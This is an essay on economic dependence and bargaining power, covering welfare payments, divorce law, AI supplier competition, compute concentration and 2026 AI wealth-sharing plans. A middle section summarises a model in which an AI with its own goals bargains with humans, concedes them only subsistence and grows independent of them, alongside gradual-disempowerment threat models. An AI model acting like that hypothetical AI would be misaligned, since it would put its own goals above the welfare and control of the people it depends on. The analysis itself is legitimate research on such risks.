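If a good alternative limits what a provider can demand, improving that alternative should lead to better treatment even for people who never use it. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) tested something close to this in *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs*. At the time, India's rural employment guarantee entitled each rural household to up to 100 days of paid public work a year, but wages often arrived late and officials stole some of the money. Andhra Pradesh began paying workers through smartcards linked to their fingerprints, which made payment faster and theft harder. The state introduced the cards in a random order across sub-districts of about 62,500 people, and the researchers compared 112 that received them early with 45 that had to wait.

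The reform raised the earnings of households registered with the scheme by 14 per cent and reduced poverty by 26 per cent. But 86 per cent of the extra income came from outside the scheme, as private employers paid higher wages and hired more people. A farm labourer could therefore gain without doing any public work.

Employers normally hire fewer people when wages rise, but the researchers think hiring rose here because a few landowners had been able to hold wages down. A landowner who employs most of a village may leave some jobs unfilled, because attracting one more worker would mean paying all of them more. Once everyone can get a reliable public job at a set wage, low pay no longer attracts enough workers, so he saves little by leaving jobs unfilled. In support of this explanation, the lowest wage workers said they would accept rose, and employment grew more in villages where fewer people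 owned the land. Returns to land fell, so some of the workers' gain probably came from landowners.

Other evidence supports the finding on wages but not the one on jobs. Imbert and Papp (2015), in *Labor Market Effects of Social Programs*, compared districts that got the original scheme early with those that got it later, and found that private wages rose but public work displaced private work. Spending may also have contributed to the result in Andhra Pradesh. Households with more money buy more from local businesses, which then need staff, and the number of non-farm businesses did grow. The experiment is good evidence that reliable public work raised private pay, but it doesn't show exactly how much of the rise came from workers' greater freedom to refuse.

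### Divorce law and violence at home

Goodin's answer to dependence on relatives was a legal right to state support. The history of American divorce law suggests that making it easier to leave can also protect people from their families.

Until the late 1960s, an American who wanted a divorce usually needed either the other spouse's agreement or proof of a fault such as adultery or cruelty. Most states then introduced unilateral divorce, which lets either spouse end the marriage alone. *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2006) uses the different timing of the change across states to estimate its effects. It estimates that suicide among women fell by 8 to 16 per cent, domestic violence against both men and women by about 30 per cent, and murders of women by their partners by 10 per cent.

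Some of this improvement must have come from marriages that ended. But Wolfers found in a separate study that the rise in divorce after these reforms disappeared within about a decade, so many couples who stayed together probably behaved differently too, since a husband who knows his wife can leave has a reason to treat her better.

The effect could have gone the other way, because unilateral divorce also lets a husband leave a wife who lives on his earnings, and she can no longer withhold her consent until he offers a decent settlement. Whether the law helps her depends partly on what she would have to live on. *Until Death Do You Part* (Dee, 2003) found no detectable change in the number of wives killed by their husbands. It did find a rise of about 21 per cent in the number of husbands killed by their wives, mainly in states whose property rules favoured men. This may mean that a legal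 right to leave did little for women who would have left with nothing.

The findings on violence and suicide also have weaknesses. The estimate for violence relies on two surveys, from the mid-1970s and 1985, and many states had changed their laws before the earlier one. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, reanalysed the suicide figures. He showed that the usual method partly compares late reformers with states that have already reformed, which can understate an effect that grows over time. But the estimated fall in suicide was much smaller when he weighted states by population.

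Studies of other countries have found opposite effects from easier divorce. Spain made divorce quicker and unilateral in 2005. *Domestic Violence and Divorce Law* (Brassiolo, 2016) found that conflict between spouses then fell by 27 to 36 per cent compared with unmarried couples, whom the law didn't affect. But *Divorce Laws and Intimate Partner Violence* (García-Ramos, 2021) found that violence rose in Mexico after similar reforms, perhaps because some men used it to stop their wives from leaving. An assessor can count a right to leave as a real alternative only if people can afford to use it and are safe while they do.

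### OpenAI and Cursor

Both studies concern people with few choices. Cursor, a tool that lets programmers choose between AI models from several companies, had many when one of its suppliers decided to leave. SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, 76 days, and refused to supply its next model, Astra.

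Cursor had several alternatives to OpenAI's models. Its chief executive said that those models served about 5 per cent of its user traffic, according to the newsletter *Access Revoked*. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic promised more computing power for its model Claude in Cursor. Grok 4.5, which Cursor had developed with its future owner, was available on every plan, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Cursor also had its own coding models, built on open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot.

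Individual programmers would have lost more by moving than Cursor did. They could have kept OpenAI's models by opening their own accounts with OpenAI and paying its standard prices, but *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) warned that several of Cursor's most convenient features would not work with these accounts. The law gave them little help, because European rules on changing cloud provider protect customers only when they are the ones leaving. They could have done nothing to prevent the cutoff, since the reason had "nothing to do with Cursor's code or its bill", according to *OpenAI Is Pulling Its Models Out of Cursor* (Gear Live, 2026).

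The independence check is less reassuring than the list. *Access Revoked* notes that in June 2025 Anthropic restricted the use of Claude by Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy it. Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use its models to build competing systems. Once Cursor belonged to a company with its own models, Anthropic could have had the same kind of reason as OpenAI to stop supplying it. Instead, Anthropic offered more. But it was also renting a great deal of computing power from Cursor's owner, SpaceX, so it had reasons to keep SpaceX happy that another model company might not have.

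OpenAI did not carry out its threat. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI extended Cursor's access when the deadline came, and on 2 December announced a new agreement that included Astra. SpaceX had just changed Cursor's name to Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (The Standard, 2026) reports that the deal has stronger protections on the use of OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that neither side disclosed the financial terms.

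Nobody outside the two companies knows whether Cursor's alternatives forced OpenAI to give in. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses by the technology site TechCrunch, for example that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public. OpenAI also got new conditions after threatening to leave, which a provider can sometimes do even when the other side has substitutes. But the alternatives did ensure that Cursor could have carried on without OpenAI, whereas a claimant with one source of income could not have waited until November to see whether her provider was bluffing.

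### Competition among AI suppliers

Cursor's position was not unusual, because buyers of AI had plenty of choice in 2026. In coding alone, Fortune (2026) lists rival agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. Bratton, in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models*, describes companies moving en masse to Anthropic's agent in late 2025 and early 2026, often at the expense of Microsoft and Cursor. So customers can change supplier quickly. But Bratton also reports that Claude Code remained dominant even after new pricing sharply raised its customers' costs. Those customers may have thought it was worth the money, or they may have built too much around it to leave.

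Open-weight models are the best evidence that no company is a sole source of AI. Once someone has downloaded a model, its maker can't take it back. Epoch AI (2025), a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* that these models are about three months behind the best closed ones. The estimate is more than a year old and relies on benchmark scores, which may not predict how well a model does a particular job. Even a lag of a year would matter little to an office that needs to read payslips, but it could matter a great deal to a company whose competitors have the newest model, or to a bank defending itself against attackers who have it.

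Downloading a model is free or cheap, but running it for millions of people takes a lot of computing power, the supply of which is more concentrated. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, compiled data on 500 AI supercomputers. Companies owned about 80 per cent of the computing power in the data, up from 40 per cent in 2019. About 75 per cent of it was in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The data cover only part of the world's total, but other sources would have to be very different to change the general picture.

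Anthropic is one of the world's richest AI companies, yet its experience shows how hard computing power can be to find at short notice. Amazon and Google already supplied it, but reportedly could not add capacity fast enough, according to The Tech Portal's *Elon Musk clarifies SpaceX’s Colossus AI lease with Anthropic* (2026). HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic then turned to SpaceX, a direct competitor, and agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 of the processors that run AI models. Musk said that SpaceX had asked for a short lease so that it could take the machines back with 90 days' notice if it needed them. The companies later changed the terms, and by October neither could give notice before January 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). The change gave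 Anthropic a few more months of security, but it still relied on a rival for part of its supply.

Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, warns that several models may depend on the same cloud company or chip supplier, so an apparent variety of products hides concentrated power. Counting models can therefore overstate the number of real alternatives, which an assessor can check by tracing each model back to its data centres and chips. Open weights remove the model maker as a sole source, but someone who rents the computers to run them depends on the rental provider instead.

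Competition among AI companies also helps their customers more than it helps people who live on AI profits. An office that buys AI services can threaten to switch to another company, but a woman who lives on a dividend funded by taxes on AI companies can't take her dividend to a competitor. If competition pushed prices down close to costs, she would pay less for AI services, but the government would have less profit to tax.

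### When wages are no longer an alternative

For most working-age people today, the main alternative to a state payment is a job. If automation leaves their labour worth little, an assessor has to exclude that alternative or value it realistically. Suppose a fifty-year-old bookkeeper who used to earn £30,000 could now earn only £12,000, as a carer, after six months of unpaid training. She would earn £6,000 in the first year. The job is still an alternative, but a poor one. It would be even worse if the state stopped a million people's payments and not just hers, because she would have to compete for a vacancy at the local care home that she might otherwise have got.

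Her other options might include relatives, charity, savings, another country's payment scheme and any assets a reform had given her. If she moved abroad, she could lose her current payment on the day she left and wait years to qualify for the new one. Relatives might take her in, but Goodin's objection to families would then fully apply to her.

The Indian experiment is therefore only a partial guide to an automated economy. Its guarantee of public work raised private pay because farmers still needed labourers. If employers need almost no workers, they will make few job offers for an income guarantee to improve.

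But an AI-funded payment could still make people less dependent on everyone except the payer. A wife with her own payment could afford to leave a violent husband, and the few people with jobs could refuse humiliating ones. The same £1,500 a month that frees a woman from her husband can also make the state her only source of income. An assessor should therefore judge each relationship separately, because a single answer about whether the payment makes people more independent would be misleading.

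### Many payers, one source of money

A population supported by AI might receive money from several organisations and seem to have nothing to fear from any of them. Suppose a man needs £2,000 a month and gets £500 from each payer in this table.

| Payer | Where the money comes from | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| National government | Taxes on four AI companies | Legislature |
| City council | A grant from the national government | Council or legislature |
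| Sovereign wealth fund | Shares in the same four companies | Fund managers or legislature |
| Charity | One founder's shares in one of those companies | Trustees |

If the four companies' profits collapsed, all the payments would be at risk. The legislature could stop three of them, worth £1,500, even if the companies stayed profitable. Under Goodin's test, the man counts as having two sources, and the one the legislature doesn't control would cover a quarter of his needs.

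The companies may also be less separate than they look. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection AI, another AI developer, will pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power through 2029, in a deal that has the chip company Nvidia on both sides. Anthropic and Reflection AI would then both rely at least partly on SpaceX's machines. A government that taxed all three companies could lose revenue from each of them if those machines failed or SpaceX withdrew them. Anthropic has other suppliers, so its profits might recover, but a household without savings could be in trouble before they did.

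Adding payers can still help. The charity's £500 would keep the man fed for a while if the legislature cut him off. But he would be better off with a payer whose money came from another source, such as land or a fund invested in other industries and countries, and whose decisions the legislature couldn't control.

### Countries that rent their AI

A government that uses AI to pay benefits or run hospitals and schools may depend on a foreign supplier much as its citizens depend on the government. If it has contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, a quarrel with one would do little damage. But all three are American companies subject to the same law, so Washington could order them to stop supplying a country at the same time, even though they compete for customers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so this is more than a theoretical possibility.

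A country that had already downloaded a Chinese open-weight model would still have it if an American order cut off access to other models, but it would be of little use if the computers that ran it were in the United States. A government that owned enough computers could keep the model running for years, though it might struggle to replace broken chips or get new ones if the United States opposed the sale.

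A company that buys AI from a competitor should make the same check. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that OpenAI's notice to Cursor turned access to models into a way to compete. The company should ask whether its other suppliers also compete with it, because any that do may have the same reason to stop supplying it.

A buyer can find out how long switching suppliers would take by switching a small share of its work first. A benefits agency could process one claim in fifty on a second model, running on computers that its main supplier doesn't control, and compare the results every month. If the main supplier then threatened to leave, the agency would already know what the second model got wrong and would mainly need to add capacity. An agency that had relied on the second supplier's marketing would have to start testing while claimants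 waited for their money.

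## Judging whether the provider needs the population

To judge asymmetry of power, an assessor compares what the provider would lose if the dependents stopped cooperating with what the dependents would lose if the provider stopped paying. A benefits agency that can move its work to a second AI supplier has some hold over the first, because the first would lose a customer. People who live on a payment have a similar hold only if they do something the payer would miss, as when a mother supported by her son looks after his children.

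How much a provider needs the population depends on how many people refuse together. Suppose a state gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on ten million workers, who get half their income from the state. If they all stopped working and paying tax, the state could not pay its staff for long, but it would not notice the loss of one worker's taxes. A ruler who can cut people off one at a time therefore has little to fear even from a population he badly needs, unless others would strike on behalf of the person he cut off. An assessor needs to know how much a joint refusal would harm the provider and whether people could organise one.

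### What people supply

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines how people could lose influence over states and economies through the ordinary adoption of AI, without any machine seizing power. It points out that the present economy depends heavily on people, with pay for labour long making up around 60 per cent of American output and consumer spending around 70 per cent. States also depend on people for taxes, soldiers and everyday obedience. The table lists these contributions and adds votes.

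| What people supply | What a joint refusal would do today | How AI could weaken its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Stop most production | AI and robots do the work |
| Taxes | Deprive the government of most of its revenue | Taxes on AI companies replace taxes on wages |
| Soldiers and police | Leave rulers unable to enforce orders | Surveillance and autonomous weapons need fewer people |
| Votes | Remove politicians from office | AI can't cast votes, but it makes persuasion cheaper |
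| Consent | Force the state to coerce people who now comply willingly | Monitoring makes coercion cheaper |
| Spending | Deprive companies of customers | Companies sell mainly to each other and to rich owners |

A government's accounts show how much it depends on taxing its people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on what happens when the powerful no longer need ordinary people, report that company taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies supplied 75 per cent, a tax strike by the whole population would cost the government a quarter of its revenue, and it might survive that for months. The government would then have more to fear from the companies than from the population. Drago and Laine warn that a country that taxed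 AI companies to fund a universal basic income could fall behind its rivals.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, soldiers and police limit rulers because they can refuse orders and because they have relatives in the population that the ruler would like to mistreat. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on LessWrong, adds that mass armies gave ordinary people grounds to demand representation. It cites an index showing that governments in at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI surveillance by 2019, but concedes that autonomous weapons will still need maintenance and supplies. A ruler with such weapons would depend on fewer people, and an assessor should find out who they are and whether they could refuse.

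Unlike the other contributions, a vote doesn't depend on having a useful skill. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, relies on this when it answers worries about disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But votes restrain a provider only if voters can form their own view of what the provider is doing and officials obey the result. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need majority approval for their policies. In its model, as AI makes persuasion cheaper, elites gain more from shaping what voters want, often by dividing them, although competition between elites can reverse this.

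Spending gives people less power over a provider than it seems to if the provider supplies the money. Suppose AI companies pay £10 billion in tax to fund a dividend, and people spend it all on the companies' products, which cost £6 billion to make. The companies get their £10 billion back but are still £6 billion worse off than if they had kept the money and made nothing. If people boycotted the products while the tax continued, the companies would lose another £4 billion, so people have some power over them. But the companies would gain more, £6 billion, by getting the tax abolished, even if they lost all these sales.

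### The argument that providers will stop providing

Drago and Laine and Kulveit and colleagues argue that rulers and firms that no longer need people will have little reason to look after them. Their argument combines claims about history with predictions:

1. Historical claim: states and firms have treated people well largely because they needed them.
2. Historical claim: rulers with income from another source have tended to provide less.
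3. Prediction: AI will do most of what rulers and firms now need people to do.
4. Prediction: providing for people will then cost rulers and firms more than it brings them.
5. Prediction: they will act accordingly, or lose out to rivals that do.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions keep serving people both because people deliberately control them, for example by voting or boycotting a company, and because institutions need human work and thought. They call the second implicit alignment. A state that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers, for example, built schools and extended political rights whether or not its rulers cared about their subjects. But other things changed during the same period. Drago and Laine list the moral and political ideas of the Enlightenment and the growth of wealth alongside incentives, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

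Rulers may have provided for workers because they feared revolt as well as because they needed their labor. Carvalho (2025) says in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that advanced economies built welfare states to stave off the threat of socialist revolution. If so, automating the factories would end the need for labor, but a ruler would also have to automate the police to end the threat of revolt.

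The main evidence for the second claim comes from rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or other resources and need little from their citizens. Drago and Laine cite research that found most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, though those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, the best-known exception, had been a stable democracy with a competent civil service for decades before it found oil. By 2025, its oil fund was worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

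Autocracies differ widely as well. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income slightly above $8,000 per head a year, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute generosity like Oman's to credible threats of revolt. So a ruler whose income doesn't depend on citizens can neglect them, but something else determines whether he does.

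The fourth step is the weakest. Drago and Laine say that powerful actors care about people because people bring in money and can affect who stays in power, through votes or threats. AI that replaced every worker would remove only the first reason. To complete the argument, they predict that states with advanced AI will spot nearly every threat to their rule, and that a regime that once bought off its people could later return to repression. They think autocracies will succumb and that democracy is probably necessary to escape. Kulveit and colleagues are less confident about democracy, because politicians might keep winning elections while relying on AI systems to work out which laws to pass, and even what the existing law is.

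The strength of competition, the mechanism in the last step, depends on how much provision costs. Suppose two countries' economies start at the same size, and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 9.5 per cent because it supports its people. After twenty years, the first would be about 10 per cent larger. A government might accept that difference in peacetime, though a general preparing for war might not. If provision halved the growth rate, few governments could ignore the cost.

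Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution shifts the burden of supporting people onto the state. When people live on taxes raised from AI, the state needs them less and they need the state more, which makes power less equal. A payment meant to protect people from losing their wages could therefore make them easier for the state to exploit, unless they still had votes, courts or some other hold over it.

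### A model of bargaining with an AI

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out more exactly how much the stronger party must need the weaker. In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. The AI has goals of its own, and at first it cares nothing for human welfare. The main quantities are these:

- x_h is the share of resources people need to be as well off as they were before AI.
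- θ is the fraction of its output that the AI could still produce if people stopped helping.
- γ is the damage people could do if bargaining failed, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with everything it needs.

The AI will concede resources only if a breakdown would cost it more. A breakdown costs it the help it loses, 1 − θ, and the damage, γ. A deal can therefore leave people better off than before AI only if

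x_h < (1 − θ) + γ.

To get people's help, the AI must also give them enough to keep working and to keep their institutions running. The next table uses invented figures and assumes that a tenth of resources is enough.

| Output lost without people's help (1 − θ) | Damage people could do (γ) | Share people need (x_h) | Can a deal leave people better off than before AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 | Yes |
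| 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | No |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 | No |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Yes |

In the second row, people still contribute a tenth of output, but they need a fifth to live as they used to, so being useful is not enough. In the third row, their power to do damage makes up the difference. In the fourth, it no longer does, because the AI doesn't need any help. In the last row, better technology lets people live as well as before on half the resources, so the same power to do damage is enough again.

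The AI's capability does not appear in the condition, but it matters indirectly because it affects γ, the share of the AI's potential output that people could destroy. If people could destroy output worth 15 when the AI could produce 100, γ would be 0.15. If the AI could later produce 1,000 and people could still destroy only 15, γ would fall to 0.015.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power will give people only enough to keep them working, or what they would have after a breakdown if that is more. Suppose people need a fifth of resources to match their old standard of living, a tenth is enough to keep them working, and a breakdown would leave them no better off than that tenth. The AI then gives them a tenth, and by the model's formula for human welfare they are 38 per cent worse off than before AI. This could happen even if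 the AI could produce nothing without them. Subsistence wages are an old example.

Mohseni assumes, without proving it, that people's usefulness and their power to do damage will decline as AI improves. If the economy keeps producing new tasks that only humans can do, the AI might never become independent of people. If people do lose both their usefulness and this power, only an AI that cares about them will leave them better off than before. How much it must care depends on what it wants. If the value it gets from extra resources keeps growing relative to what people would gain from them, it must care about people almost to the exclusion of its own goals.

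### From an AI to the people who own it

Mohseni says that if AI remains a tool, the people who control it are the second party in the model, and the question becomes how much they care about everyone else. Much of the reasoning still applies. An owner who doesn't care about the public and whose machines need no human help loses something with every acre or kilowatt that other people use.

Another of Mohseni's results applies particularly well to citizens. If the stronger party can buy the same input from several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. Truck drivers in one region can't bargain for much if drivers elsewhere will do the work, however badly the owners need drivers. People have power only if together they control something that nobody else can supply. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small elite controls the chips or other inputs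 on which AI depends. The elite stays better off than before AI, without needing anybody's goodwill, until the AI is almost independent. Everyone else needs goodwill much earlier. An assessor who asked only whether AI companies still needed "people" could miss this difference, because the companies might need a few thousand engineers and hardly anyone else.

Other parts apply less well. Owners compete with each other, and a politician or company losing to its rivals might offer the public a better deal in return for support. Mohseni shows that competition for human help can raise its price only as far as the value of that help, but the argument concerns production, and a vote can be worth a great deal to a politician who needs no workers. The assumption of unlimited appetite is also less convincing for a rich person, who can consume only so much, than for a company or army that must outbuild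 its rivals.

In the model, an institution protects people by reducing what others gain from mistreating them. Mohseni argues that this protection lasts only as long as someone is willing and able to enforce it, and the same is true of courts and constitutions that protect citizens from owners. If judges rule that a dividend must continue, police officers may have to make a company hand over the tax, so an assessor needs to know whom the officers, or the machines that replace them, would obey.

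*Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models a direct conflict between workers and the owners of capital. The workers may revolt, but a revolt succeeds only if enough of them join, and each knows only roughly how strong the regime is. Automation widens the gap between owners and workers, which makes a successful revolt more likely. A state that represents the owners can respond by limiting automation, redistributing income or repressing the workers.

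In this model, the state redistributes through a public good that workers lose if they revolt. The prospect of losing it deters them, so a provider might want dependents even if it needed nothing else from them. But as automation spreads, the state must redistribute more to prevent a revolt, while repression costs a fixed share of output. Suppose repression costs 15 per cent of output. If redistributing 5 per cent were enough to prevent a revolt, the owners would prefer to redistribute. If automation raised the amount needed to 25 per cent, repression would be cheaper.

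Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that such an economy tends towards repression in the long run unless the threat of revolt is very weak or repression is very expensive. In an extension, owners find even democracy less acceptable as their capital grows, and they eventually support a coup. These results assume that owners act together through the state, but governments have responded in different ways to workers who feared displacement. When Mexican miners feared that machines would replace them, the state repressed them. American governments faced similar protests, including the coal strikes of 1902 and 1943, and found new ways to compensate the workers.

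The two models seem to have opposite implications for whether threats protect people. Mohseni recommends preserving people's ability to harm an AI that doesn't need them, because this will be their only hold over it. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, a stronger threat of revolt makes repression more attractive. They differ because the stronger party in Mohseni's model can't spend money to remove the threat. The ability to do harm therefore protects people best if the provider can't cheaply take it away. Police with drones can easily disperse a crowd in a square, but it is harder to deal with ten thousand technicians in several countries who could each refuse to repair a data centre, as long as robots can't do the repairs.

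### Support for people whose work is not needed

Essentially every developed country makes large transfers to the destitute, the disabled and especially the elderly, without needing their work. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026) see no law of nature against such transfers continuing indefinitely, and argue that the fear of abandonment may therefore be too fatalistic.

Trammell and Ho also explain why rich people might keep paying taxes. A rich person who evades tax faces courts and inspectors funded by other rich people's taxes. The others pay because they would face the same treatment if they didn't. This arrangement could last even if poor people couldn't threaten anyone. Trammell and Ho concede that it is fragile, since the rich could renegotiate it among themselves, and that people might reasonably want a stronger guarantee.

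One weakness of the comparison with pensioners is that they live among workers who pay tax, can strike and mostly want pensions to continue. A fully automated economy would have no such productive majority to protect dependents from the owners. Trammell and Ho could answer that for generations workers have had the power to abandon pensioners and have not used it. Whether owners would also support dependents depends on why workers support pensioners.

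Part of the reason is that the elderly are numerous and can vote against a party that cuts their pensions. Many countries treat them more generously than the unemployed, which fits this explanation, although taxpayers may also think them more deserving. Severely disabled people are too few to win elections by themselves and children can't vote, but both receive public support because other people consider their interests when voting. If support depends on votes, an AI-supported population would be in a stronger position than pensioners are now, because it would be the majority. It would keep that advantage only while elections decided who controlled the money and the police.

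Family ties give workers another reason to pay for state pensions. Without them, many would have to support their own parents, as Goodin pointed out about cuts in public provision. Workers' support for a general scheme may also protect people without children, since a childless pensioner usually gets a pension on the same terms as a mother of four. If AI supported the population, most people would have similar ties to its owners if many families held AI shares. But if 10,000 people owned nearly everything and each had 100 close relatives and friends, those ties would reach at most a million people, or under 2 per cent of a country of 60 million. The owners could also support those relatives and friends privately and leave everyone else out.

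Workers expect to grow old, so they pay for pensions partly to provide for themselves later. This motive is weaker for supporting people disabled from birth, since no adult taxpayer can join that group, although any might have a disabled child. It would do little for a population supported by AI. The owner of a robot factory expects to grow old, but not poor. If he thought he had a 1 per cent chance of losing everything, a tax of half his income would be very expensive insurance. The motive would be stronger if fortunes in AI were easy to lose, or if ownership changed hands often.

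Foreign aid gives some idea of how much people will pay when all three reasons are weak. The very poor in other countries can't vote where the taxpayers live, have few relatives among them, and live in poverty most taxpayers never expect to share. Rich countries' aid rarely exceeds 1 per cent of national income, while the average developed country spends around a fifth of its output on social programmes at home. Distance and doubts about whether aid works explain some of the gap, but people seem to pay much less out of goodwill alone than when votes, family ties and self-interest all give them reason to.

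In a much richer economy, providers with only a little goodwill could still give people a great deal. If automation multiplied output a hundredfold, half of 1 per cent of it would equal half of what the economy produces today. That could buy plenty of food, clothing and medicine for everybody, even if good housing remained scarce. But a donor government can cut its aid when its own budget is tight, and the people who live on the aid cannot vote against the cut.

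## Testing the AI wealth-sharing plans of 2026

An AI company's offer to share its wealth usually resembles foreign aid more than a pension, because the giver decides how much to give and to whom. On 18 October 2026, Anthropic said it would put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. Early the next morning, Elon Musk promised to give one of his SpaceX shares to "every kid in America" in 2027. The Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* links both offers to worry about jobs. In a June survey by the Pew Research Center, 71 per cent of American adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

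Under other plans, the state would make the payments. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the large AI companies, OpenAI has proposed a public wealth fund, and the US administration has talked about an AI dividend. Whether any of these plans would meet Goodin's conditions depends on who chooses the recipients and the amounts, who can change or end the plan, and what the recipients own or can enforce. It also depends on the size of the payments, because nobody acutely needs a few dollars a year.

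### Anthropic's fund

Sultan and Shah, in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund*, report the terms Anthropic announced. The fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Stockholders had to approve the initial 5 per cent stake. The board could then add 2 per cent of Anthropic's shares for every 50 per cent the company's value rose above a baseline. The fund might give to non-profits, pay "specific populations" directly or deal with AI's effects on workers, but none of its equity would go to lobbying or political donations. Anthropic left the fund's governance for a later announcement.

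These terms give recipients nothing to enforce. In Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), the law professor Steven Dean points out that the LLC need not give anything away and Anthropic could take all the money back. An American charitable foundation has to give away 5 per cent of its assets each year, which would be $4 billion if it held these shares and they were worth $80 billion. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's 2015 pledge of 99 per cent of their Facebook shares had the same weakness, because they also chose an LLC.

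Anthropic argues that an LLC allows more kinds of giving. The company wrote that "bolder approaches may be needed" and that the fund would have "the versatility to pursue them", according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. This versatility is discretion in Goodin's sense, since the fund could start paying laid-off bookkeepers one year and stop the next. Titmuss would have seen the benefit of discretion, because nobody writing rules in 2026 can know which workers AI will have displaced by 2031. But he defended it as an addition to what claimants already received by right, and Anthropic's fund would not give anyone a right to payment.

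### What the share-offering filing settled

Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, made it clearer who would make the decisions. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that the fund will hold Class N shares, which carry no vote until the fund sells them. This answers the investor Vijar Kohli's early complaint that whoever ran the fund would gain influence over Anthropic.

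Anthropic's leaders will have a great deal of influence over the fund. The seven co-founders jointly control a single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust will elect a majority of the board, though thezvi reckons the founders and employees together can overrule it. The board decides whether the fund gets more shares. It will presumably have the last word on payments too, because the company wholly owns the fund, unless Anthropic's promised governance rules provide otherwise.

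The people in charge will also change. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most of the founders have gone and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, and the trust will still choose most of them. Somebody living on the fund's payments in 2045 might therefore depend on trustees who haven't been appointed yet. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day of the listing that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure". His promise doesn't bind his successors, so an assessor can believe him and still record that the company has discretion.

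Accounts of the fund's status differ slightly. Earlier in November, Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* described the 5 per cent as a pledge. After the listing, UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, citing the technology site TechCrunch, reported that the fund had received nearly 850 million shares. The difference hardly matters for Goodin's test, because even a completed transfer would have moved the shares from Anthropic to a company that Anthropic owns.

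Anthropic has little reason to want them back at present. It raised $81 billion by selling shares in November, and The Irish Times puts its cash at about $230 billion. But it has also agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Boston 25 News that the test will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its managers must weigh the public interest as well as profit, but experts in the same report say its filing leaves it wide leeway in how it measures the benefit. OpenAI has the same legal form, and an assessor should not treat it as a safeguard for people who live on either company's money.

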